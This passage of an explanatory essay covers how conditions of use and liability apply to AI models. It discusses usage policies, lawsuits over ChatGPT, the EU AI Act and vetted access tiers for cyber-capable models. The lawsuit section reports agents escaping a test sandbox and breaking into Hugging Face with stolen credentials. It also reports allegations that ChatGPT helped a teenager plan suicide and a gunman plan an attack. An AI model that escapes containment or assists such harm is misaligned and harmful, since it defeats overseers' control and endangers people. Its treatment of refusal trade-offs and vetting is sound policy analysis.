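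Multidata was right to ask users to verify the results. A hand calculation or a single measurement in a water tank would have exposed the doubled treatment time before the first patient was treated. The patients received twice their intended dose, yet a claim that *verified* results are safe would still hold, just as AortaGeomRecon's top goal still holds when users are careless.

The physicists had the right training, wanted to protect their patients, and deliberately got around the limit. A warning addressed to "qualified persons" would not have excluded them.

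Set beside the steering example, the accident suggests six features that make a condition of use dependable.

| Feature | Steering motor | Panama |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier knows who has received the condition | The steering supplier receives the safety manual and takes on its conditions | Multidata said it did not know it still had this customer |
| The condition is specific enough to fail | Power off within 50 milliseconds | Verify results "through independent means", with no method or frequency |
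| The recipient must show evidence before use | Bench tests, on file | Nobody had to show that they had verified a plan |
| Someone independent can withhold approval | An assessor reviews the file before release | The department had applied for authorisation in 1997 and was treating patients without it |
| A change reopens the question | A new design needs a new analysis | Staff changed the method without testing it or writing it down |
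| The product enforces what it can | The watchdog acts without waiting for anyone's decision | The program counted entries, and accepted five blocks disguised as one |

One accident can't prove that every row is necessary, and the IAEA's team blamed a combination of human and technical causes. Still, any one of several missing features would have had a good chance of stopping the accident. A rule that no treatment could start without a second calculation would probably have stopped it on the first day, and so would a program that rejected any outline with two loops.

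The last row deserves the most weight because it depends least on the hospital. The IAEA recommended that manufacturers test software to make it "as foolproof as possible" and include warnings, both on the screen and in the manual, about departing from the instructions. Multidata could fairly reply that checking a plan independently is basic practice in medical physics. But staff were under pressure and could not otherwise meet a doctor's request, so they had an obvious reason to look for a way round the limit. This is the "line of least resistance" that designers are supposed to expect under ISO 12100.

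The table does not include punishment. The physicists believed their method was correct, so the prospect of prison gave them no reason to stop. Punishing them might make other physicists check more carefully, but it did not help the 28 patients, and it took two trained people away from a country that had very few.

Even after the deaths, information alone was a weak safeguard. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent American hospitals *Information Notice 2001-08* (2001), which described the accident and asked them to consider whether it applied to them. It did not require them to act or reply in writing. A conscientious hospital would have reviewed its procedures, but nobody would necessarily have found out if others had not.

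### Conditions of use for general-purpose models

Like the developer of a safety element out of context, the developer of a general-purpose model releases it without knowing what others will build with it. Much of the industrial scheme can carry over when another company builds a product on the model.

Suppose a software firm uses a model to turn doctors' consultations into notes. The developer could state, as an assumption of use, that a clinician reads and approves every note before it enters a patient's record. The firm could block unapproved notes, which would move the condition from the bottom of the order of preference towards the top. It could also plant errors in test notes and measure how many the clinicians catch, and an assessor could read the results. If clinicians caught only 60% of the errors, the condition would have visibly failed, even though a clinician had approved every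 note.

Health standards already provide for such a chain. Under ISO's healthcare guidance, a care provider builds its own assurance case on top of the manufacturer's, for the place where its staff will use the product. The guidance includes a pattern for assurance cases about AI. This arrangement suits a hospital, which is a known organisation with managers, records and a legal duty to its patients, but it offers much less to a developer whose model anyone with an account can use.

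The comparison between a model and a chip also fails on engineering grounds. A chip maker assumes one kind of use and can analyse the failures that matter in it. It can measure how often a chip fails at a given temperature, and the figure will be roughly right on any circuit board at that temperature. A model's error rate depends on what people ask it. A developer who measures a 2% error rate on medical questions in English has learned little about legal questions in Thai, so whoever builds a legal product in Thailand must test the model again. It is worth the developer making that testing a condition of use, but each test provides evidence about only one product.

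Conditions of use are harder to apply to direct users. Someone who opens a chatbot at home is last in the chain, like the railway that had to put the watchdog test in its maintenance plan. Unlike the railway, that person has no engineers or assessor, and no one expects them to file evidence before asking a question. The last of the six features in the table, making the product enforce the conditions it can, is the only one a developer can supply without that person's help.

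The industrial schemes also assume that the recipient wants the condition to hold. A steering supplier might cut corners, but it doesn't want its customers to crash, and it could lose its reputation, contract and business if investigators found that it had faked a bench test. Even in Panama, the staff started looking for the fault once their patients fell ill. A person who uses a model to plan an attack will not report that a condition has failed, because they intend the harm. Anyone can also lie about their job or intentions in a chat window, so an assurance case that uses such statements as evidence again depends on users' good faith.

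## Usage policies and who answers for a breach

AI companies' contracts contain conditions much like the one on AortaGeomRecon's opening screen. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a "qualified person" to review certain kinds of advice before anyone relies on it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, require a licensed professional to be involved in some products. Both companies can close the account of a customer who breaks these rules, but it is much less clear that the rules make the customer liable for injuries.

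### The clauses side by side

Anthropic's rule covers advice and decisions in eleven areas, including law, medicine, credit, hiring and public benefits. Suppose a firm sells an app that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to recommend changes to patients' medication. Before a recommendation reaches a patient, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The firm must also tell the patient that AI produced the recommendation.

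OpenAI prohibits customers from building or offering tools that give others tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A separate clause prohibits automating high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, credit and medicine without human review.

| | AortaGeomRecon's warning | Anthropic's high-risk rule | OpenAI's licence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
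| Who must be qualified | Whoever runs the program | Whoever reviews the advice or decision | A professional involved in the advice |
| What makes them qualified | No definition | Training or experience in the field, and a licence where the law requires one | A licence |
| What they must do | Read the instructions and supply a valid scan | Review the recommendation before anyone uses it | Be involved to an "appropriate" degree |
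| Who checks this beforehand | Nobody | The customer | The customer |
| What happens on breach | Nothing | A warning, restricted access, suspension or termination | Loss of access or other penalties, with an appeal |

Anthropic's definition is the most useful of the three because a firm could apply it when choosing a reviewer. The policy also makes that reviewer responsible for the accuracy of whatever the firm delivers, though busy professionals may not review such advice properly. OpenAI's clause on high-stakes actions is less strict, since any human can do the reviewing.

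Anthropic's strictest conditions concern machinery. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time. Limits on speed, force or dose must come from the equipment itself or from a controller independent of the model. Like the watchdog in the steering motor, these limits protect people even when the person in charge is not paying attention.

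### People who ask for themselves

OpenAI's licence rule used to be broader. In October 2025 the company banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a professional was involved. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reported that ChatGPT would continue to discuss people's health and legal problems, though many had concluded that it would stop. In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson told clients that the tools would work as before and described the revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

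The 2026 wording applies to those who build or offer tools for others, so a person who asks ChatGPT about their own medication does not break it. Anthropic's wording is less clear. Its rule covers "anyone" who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, but it describes advice that someone gives to an individual, which fits a business better than a patient asking for themselves.

As part of a usage policy, the licence rule binds OpenAI's customers but not OpenAI itself. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on an October 2026 lawsuit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive, and that it was in effect practising medicine without a licence. If another company had built such a tool on OpenAI's model, the rule would have required that company to involve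 a professional. It placed no such requirement on OpenAI, because ChatGPT is OpenAI's own product.

### How the companies enforce their policies

OpenAI once checked customers' products in advance. According to the changelog at the end of its policies, developers needed approval for their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until that November. OpenAI then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared.

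Under its old system, OpenAI knew who was building what and could withhold approval, which are some of the features that make conditions dependable in the car and railway industries. It still requires prior approval for a few kinds of customer, such as national security agencies and platforms that resell direct access to its models. Reviewing every product would be far more expensive now, and reviewers could not know what a customer's users would do later.

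Monitoring finds some breaches much more easily than others. A request for malicious code is itself evidence of a breach, but if a firm skips the doctor's review, its requests may look exactly like those of a firm that complies, because the review takes place outside the provider's system. Anthropic could ask the firm for records, as an assessor would, but its policy does not require customers to file any.

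In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley found that model makers had suspended accounts but had not sued users for damages or an injunction. They think this is because the companies' terms of use might not be enforceable, partly because a company may own no copyright in what its model produces.

A provider can close an account without going to court. This is a serious penalty for a business that depends on the model, but a weaker one for someone who can open another account. Anthropic forbids banned users from doing so, but they have already broken other rules and may break this one too.

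OpenAI writes in its policies, "We assume the very best of our users." Smith and Lin made the same assumption about AortaGeomRecon's users. Unlike them, OpenAI also monitors its users, so its safety does not depend entirely on the assumption.

### Whether a term can move liability

A contract binds the people who accept it. An AI provider and a software firm can agree that the firm will pay if its product injures a patient. Neither the patient nor a stranger attacked by a malicious user is a party to that agreement, so either can still sue the provider if the law gives them a claim.

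Even a user who accepted the terms may be able to sue. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and struck a man on the forehead. California's Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable, so he did not have to prove that it had been careless. The court noted that courts refuse to let a manufacturer "define the scope of its own responsibility for defective products".

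Whether a chatbot is a product in this sense is still disputed. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI, another chatbot company, to proceed where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. If courts generally take this view, providers will probably turn to defences that manufacturers already use, three of which depend on who the user was or what the user knew.

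Under the misuse defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability if someone used its product in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen. California's standard jury instructions require the misuse to be "so highly extraordinary" that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. If the misuse was foreseeable, the jury can still reduce the damages by the injured user's share of the fault. If the loss were $1 million and the user were 30% at fault, the manufacturer would pay $700,000.

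Under the sophisticated-user doctrine, a manufacturer need not warn trained people about a danger already known in their trade. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician said he had inhaled a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant is heated. California's Supreme Court ruled against him because technicians with his training could reasonably be expected to know of the danger, whether or not he knew of it himself. The doctrine therefore assumes an identifiable group with a known level of training.

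Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, a drug maker may warn the doctor instead of the patient. The doctrine is based on the assumption that the doctor will weigh the warning against that patient's needs. A federal appeals court named the doctrine in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), a case about a drug that damaged a patient's sight. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), another appeals court refused to apply it to a mass vaccination clinic, where people received a polio vaccine without individual assessment. The manufacturer had to make sure the warning reached them directly.

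The reviewer in Anthropic's policy resembles the learned intermediary. If a software firm has a doctor check every recommendation, Anthropic could reasonably argue that it need only inform the firm and the doctor. Someone who consults a chatbot alone has no such reviewer and is in much the same position as the people at the vaccination clinic.

The last two doctrines also concern only whether a manufacturer gave enough information. After an attack, the complaint will usually be that the product should have refused a request, and these doctrines are of little help with that.

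### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known test of a usage policy as a defence is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a Californian high-school student, died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their complaint makes seven claims. Four allege defective design or a failure to warn, under strict liability and negligence. The others are for unfair business practices, wrongful death and the harm Adam suffered before he died.

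The parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it, and that it then helped him plan his death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their claims that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. In the complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a 2026 article from the University of Minnesota's law journals, explains that the strict-liability claim depends on how safely an ordinary customer would expect ChatGPT to behave.

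OpenAI answered in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and pointed out that Adam had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" (PC Gamer, *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*).

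OpenAI cited its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited both bypassing ChatGPT's safety measures and using it for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. OpenAI maintained that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and gave the court the full transcripts.

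The terms only weakly support the claim that this use was unforeseeable. OpenAI banned using ChatGPT for self-harm because it expected some people to try it. If its monitoring also flagged Adam's messages, as his parents allege, OpenAI had a warning about this particular user. California also lets minors cancel most contracts, so it is doubtful that the terms bound him.

OpenAI's argument about causation does not depend on the terms, and may be stronger than its argument based on them. A jury could find the chatbot defective and still doubt that it caused the death. The jury could also assign part of the fault to Adam, although it would have to consider his age and state of mind.

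In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) includes *Raine* among the cases. In October, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that lawyers expected four new suits to join the proceeding. The court has not yet decided whether a breach of the terms helps OpenAI.

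### When a user harms someone else

Adam Raine was both the user and the person who died. In other cases the victim was somebody else.

In April 2025 a gunman opened fire at Florida State University. The widow of one victim says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow argues that constitutional free speech protections do not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

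The gunman broke OpenAI's terms, which ban violence, but the breach matters less here because his victims never accepted those terms. The court will have to consider what OpenAI could have known and whether it owed the victims any protection.

In another case, OpenAI allegedly did know about the misuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports a woman's claims that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass her, and that OpenAI called her abuse report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. By April 2026 OpenAI had suspended the account, and a judge ordered the company to keep it locked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

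The man may be responsible for everything he did, and a criminal court can punish him for it. But his ex-girlfriend needed someone to cut off his access, and only OpenAI could do that.

### California's suit over OpenAI's own agents

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over an attack that no customer had ordered. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw.

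*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and accuses it of misleading the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices he considers dangerous. The state also alleges unfair and unlawful business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

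OpenAI's spokesman responded that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports.

If a customer had told an agent to break into Hugging Face, OpenAI could have pointed to its ban on breaching other people's systems. But OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so it has no customer to blame. The case will depend on OpenAI's safeguards and on what it promised the public.

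The incident also makes user responsibility harder to apply to ordinary customers. Anthropic makes users responsible for their agents' compliance with its policy. This is fair when a customer tells an agent to break into a system, but less so when the agent does it while pursuing a harmless goal. American courts have only begun to deal with the problem. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that, under the main US hacking law, a person, not an AI agent, "accesses" a computer. Masnick (2026) writes in Techdirt that the hard part is working out which person.

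### European rules

The European Union's new AI Act sets duties that companies must fulfil before and during use, and its new Product Liability Directive governs compensation afterwards. The two laws start to apply at different times.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | The model's provider | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | The system's provider and the organisation using it | Originally 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to move this to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
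| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, and in some cases importers and others | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |

#### Intended purpose and competent staff

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems closely follow safety engineering. The provider states an *intended purpose*, which includes the conditions of use. It must then assess the risks of that purpose and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines much as safety engineers do. The definition does not exclude deliberate harm. To reduce those risks, the provider must choose measures in the same order of preference as a machine's designer, with information and training last.

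The organisation that uses the system, called a *deployer*, must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority". This oversight duty resembles Anthropic's requirement for a qualified reviewer, except that a public authority can enforce it. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so the duty does not apply to them.

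Since 2 February 2025, deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, have had to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy". The European Commission proposed later that year to replace this looser duty with official encouragement.

Under the Act, a usage policy can shift responsibility in one situation. If a company takes a general-purpose system and uses it to rank job applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider normally has to give the company information and technical access. However, it does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Anthropic allows such uses with a qualified reviewer, so its policy probably does not exempt it from handing over documentation.

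#### Providers of general-purpose models

The Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation that includes the usage policy, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It does not require the model to have a single intended purpose.

Providers of the most capable models must also test them, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning harms that could spread widely across the EU. The Act's preamble mentions intentional misuse as a source of such risks, so a provider cannot meet this duty merely by forbidding misuse in its terms. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

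#### Compensation

The new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. National governments have until 9 December 2026 to write it into their own law. It replaces a 1985 law, which still covers products that reached the market before that date.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, although a court can presume either point when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as misuse resulting from lapses of concentration or the behaviour of children. The preamble also states that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

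Two of the directive's rules limit what a usage policy can achieve:

- A manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.
- If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer remains fully liable to the victim. A court can reduce the compensation only if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was also at fault.

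Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a patient's medical device. The criminal's guilt would not reduce the provider's liability to the patient, but the patient would first have to show that the model was defective. Criminal use does not by itself make a model defective, any more than it makes a kitchen knife defective. The patient would have a better case if competing models refused the same request, or if the provider had ignored a known way around its safeguards.

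In 2025 the Commission dropped a companion proposal on carelessness in the use of AI, so claims over careless use still depend on each country's law.

### Who should answer

The case for making users responsible is that they choose how to use the software. Someone who asks for help with a fraud knows it is a fraud, while the provider may see only a request for a polite letter. The user may also be the only one who knows the setting, such as whether a doctor will read the answer. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Brenda Leong says people bear "some level of responsibility" for understanding that the machine is not their lawyer or doctor.

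Making providers liable for everything their users do would also harm honest people, since providers would refuse more legitimate requests and watch their customers more closely. Security researchers, novelists and worried patients would lose useful help because others might misuse it.

The case against relying on users is partly economic. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. A provider can see patterns across millions of conversations, and one change to a model or a filter affects all of them. A victim can do almost nothing in advance to prevent the harm. An attacker could prevent it at no cost by not attacking, but will not choose to. The attacker may also be abroad, penniless or dead by the time anyone sues.

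American courts often judge carelessness with a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A party is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the loss if the harm occurs. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million loss from 1% to 0.4%. The expected saving is 0.6% of $500 million, or $3 million a year, which is more than the filter costs, so the provider should install it.

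But the filter also blocks some honest users. If it wrongly refuses three million requests a year and each refusal costs the user 50 cents in lost time, the total cost of the precaution rises to $3.5 million, and it is no longer worthwhile. These figures are invented, but much of the real disagreement is about how much harm a safeguard prevents and how much legitimate work it obstructs. A provider that could tell honest professionals from attackers could exempt the professionals and keep the filter for everyone else at a lower cost.

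The argument from choice is a good reason to punish the attacker, but it does not show that the provider should do nothing. Holding one party responsible does not make the other less responsible. A bank robber is fully guilty even if the bank left its vault open, and customers can still blame the bank for leaving it open.

In *I'm planning to launch a product using Claude*, Anthropic calls safety "a shared responsibility" and describes committed partners as a second line of defence. The firm in the medication example can be such a partner, but an anonymous user who intends harm cannot.

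## Access tiers for verified professionals

Companies pay security testers to break into their systems, so a tester's requests to an AI model often look like a criminal's. A provider that blocks these requests for everyone also blocks defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI now let people apply to have some blocks lifted. This application process is the closest AI counterpart to AortaGeomRecon's "qualified persons" warning, except that the provider checks the person before giving access.

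### From chosen partners to open applications

Anthropic began by giving access to partners it had chosen. On 7 April, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that the companies would use an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to prepare their defences. Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

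The project started with roughly 50 partners. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Meeting this criterion shows that an organisation needs protection but is little evidence of whether a particular employee can be trusted with the model, so Anthropic also required each new partner to meet its security requirements.

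By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and volunteer programmers to need such tools, far more than it could choose individually.

Anthropic already had a second route, the Cyber Verification Program, which let vetted applicants use its less capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks, at a single level of access. In October 2026 Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos models to all of them. An earlier version of the *Cyber Verification Program* article, also from October, states that Glasswing members will move to the highest tier and will need no new approval for current models.

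### Anthropic's three tiers

The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* article uses a few security terms. An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw. A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and a *red team* is a group that carries out such attacks to test an organisation's defences.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
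|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit for organisations | 75 | 25 |
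| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews currently take longer | None |

People do not need the programme for everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws, which the ordinary models will do. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while it waits. Anyone Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days.

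#### Evidence about the applicant

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and accept the terms, but neither has to show a professional qualification. Defense Access therefore depends mainly on Anthropic knowing who the user is.

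Red Team Access requires proof of professional standing, and the proof depends on the applicant:

- **An established testing firm** needs one item from a short list. It can show a testing accreditation, such as one from the industry body CREST, or full membership of FIRST, an association of incident-response teams. It can also show that it is authorised to number entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, or that it has recently received credit there for finding one.
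- **A smaller firm with none of these** must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It also needs a contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed.
- **A company's own red team** must prove that the company has a security programme, for instance with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a scheme that has paid outsiders for reporting flaws for at least 12 months. The company names the team and its leader, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It then adds certificates, published work or a redacted test report.
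- **A government red team** needs the same things as a company's team, apart from proof of a security programme.

Meeting one of these descriptions does not guarantee approval. Applicants for Specialized Access must also show they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

Anthropic asks applicants for links to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's page. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot is usually not enough, and the name on the evidence must match the applicant's. At least in the upper tiers, Anthropic therefore defines in advance what makes a user "qualified", as Smith and colleagues did for the expert reviewers of their 3dfim+ case.

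#### Security of the account

Vetting applicants does little to prevent misuse if a thief can take over an approved account. Organisations applying for Defense Access must attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. They must also replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that a program uses in place of a login, so anyone who copies it can use the model.

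From 15 December 2026, the login method in this tier must also resist phishing, so that a fake website cannot capture and reuse a user's credentials. Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys on the same day and recommends a system that issues temporary credentials instead.

The two higher tiers already require phishing-resistant logins. Organisations in these tiers must also attest that they use company accounts and devices under their control, limit outgoing network connections, and carry out background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection.

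Anthropic's developer console enforces some of these rules. A workspace in either of the two higher tiers stays inactive until an administrator turns off API keys. The console also counts users, including every administrator. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

#### What stays monitored and prohibited

Members must normally let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the default period for Mythos models as 30 days. By default, the programme also requires that people can review whatever the automatic monitoring flags.

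Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Every tier also prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent", but an attacker can avoid this rule by not stating their intent. The usage policy still applies in full, and the programme loosens only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a verified penetration tester who asks about dangerous biological viruses gets the same treatment as anyone else.

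### When members serve customers

Approval covers work on the member's own systems and independent research into other people's software that follows established rules for reporting flaws. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs further approval for each service or product. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the customer can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
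| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool, without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data retention on |
| Unconstrained product | Use any other kind of tool, including one that lets customers prompt the model | Not yet available |

The earlier October version of the rules still kept constrained products closed. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the distinction exists because the riskiest behaviour occurs when someone has direct access to the model and can steer it towards harm. A customer who receives only a list of suggested repairs cannot ask the model for an exploit.

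In railway signalling, each company either fulfils a safety condition or passes it on. A security firm that offers a managed service fulfils the condition that users be qualified, because its own staff use the model. Nobody has to check the customers' qualifications. If customers could prompt the model themselves, the firm would have to pass the condition on to people Anthropic had never checked.

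The customer's purpose can still matter. A firm could in good faith test a system for a client who had no right to order the test, and the client would learn from the report where the system was weak. An officer of the firm must approve the application for each service, which at least gives a named person a reason to ask who the client is. A firm that serves customers without approval can be removed from the programme.

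### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, admitted a broad group from early on. It launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals. In April, a week after Glasswing began, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

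By May there were three levels of access, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed responses to similar requests at each one.

| Level | Demonstrate a published flaw in a test environment | Try the same attack on a live system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 for everyone | Refused, with an offer of safer help such as checking for affected versions | No example given |
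| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Completed | Refused, with an offer to help find and repair exposed systems |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No example given | Completed |

The live-system request named a target but included no proof that the target's owner had agreed to the test. At the highest access level, the decision to help therefore rests on what OpenAI learned about the user beforehand, the user's promise to stay within the law, and monitoring.

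#### Two layers of refusal

In August OpenAI renamed the levels. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, and Daybreak Red is for advanced research and authorised attacks. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test that used requests for advanced attack techniques:

| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
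| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it switches off only the separate system that screens requests, and OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 Sol itself to refuse the most dangerous ones. For Red, OpenAI trained a different model that refuses far less. The test covered only advanced requests, so it does not measure how much Blue helps with the ordinary defensive work it is meant for. The test does show that most of the additional risk is in Red, so OpenAI's checks on users matter most there.

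#### The current rules for GPT-6 models

OpenAI has since become stricter with its newer general models. Its help pages describe the current arrangement as follows.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
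| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval for this model |

After approval, an administrator still has to enable the access before it takes effect. On the newer models, it must also be turned on for each request, so a tester writing an ordinary email can leave the standard safeguards in place.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and have a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI does not accept a software version of the key. Organisations approved for GPT-6 Cyber must pass a check of their security setup before using it. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which introduced the model in November, describes it as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. That training may keep the model on an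 authorised target, but it does not help if the user names a target they have no permission to test.

Members may not extend Daybreak to their own customers. Companies that want to do so apply to a separate partner programme, whose members include Accenture, IBM and KPMG, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. OpenAI allows partners two options, much like Anthropic's. They can offer products with limited functions and curated output, or services in which their own trained staff operate the model.

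### Life-sciences programmes

Biology poses a similar problem, since research on a dangerous virus can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Claude Mythos is for vetted users. Scientists seek access to Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program. The program was invitation-only in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), but researchers can now apply.

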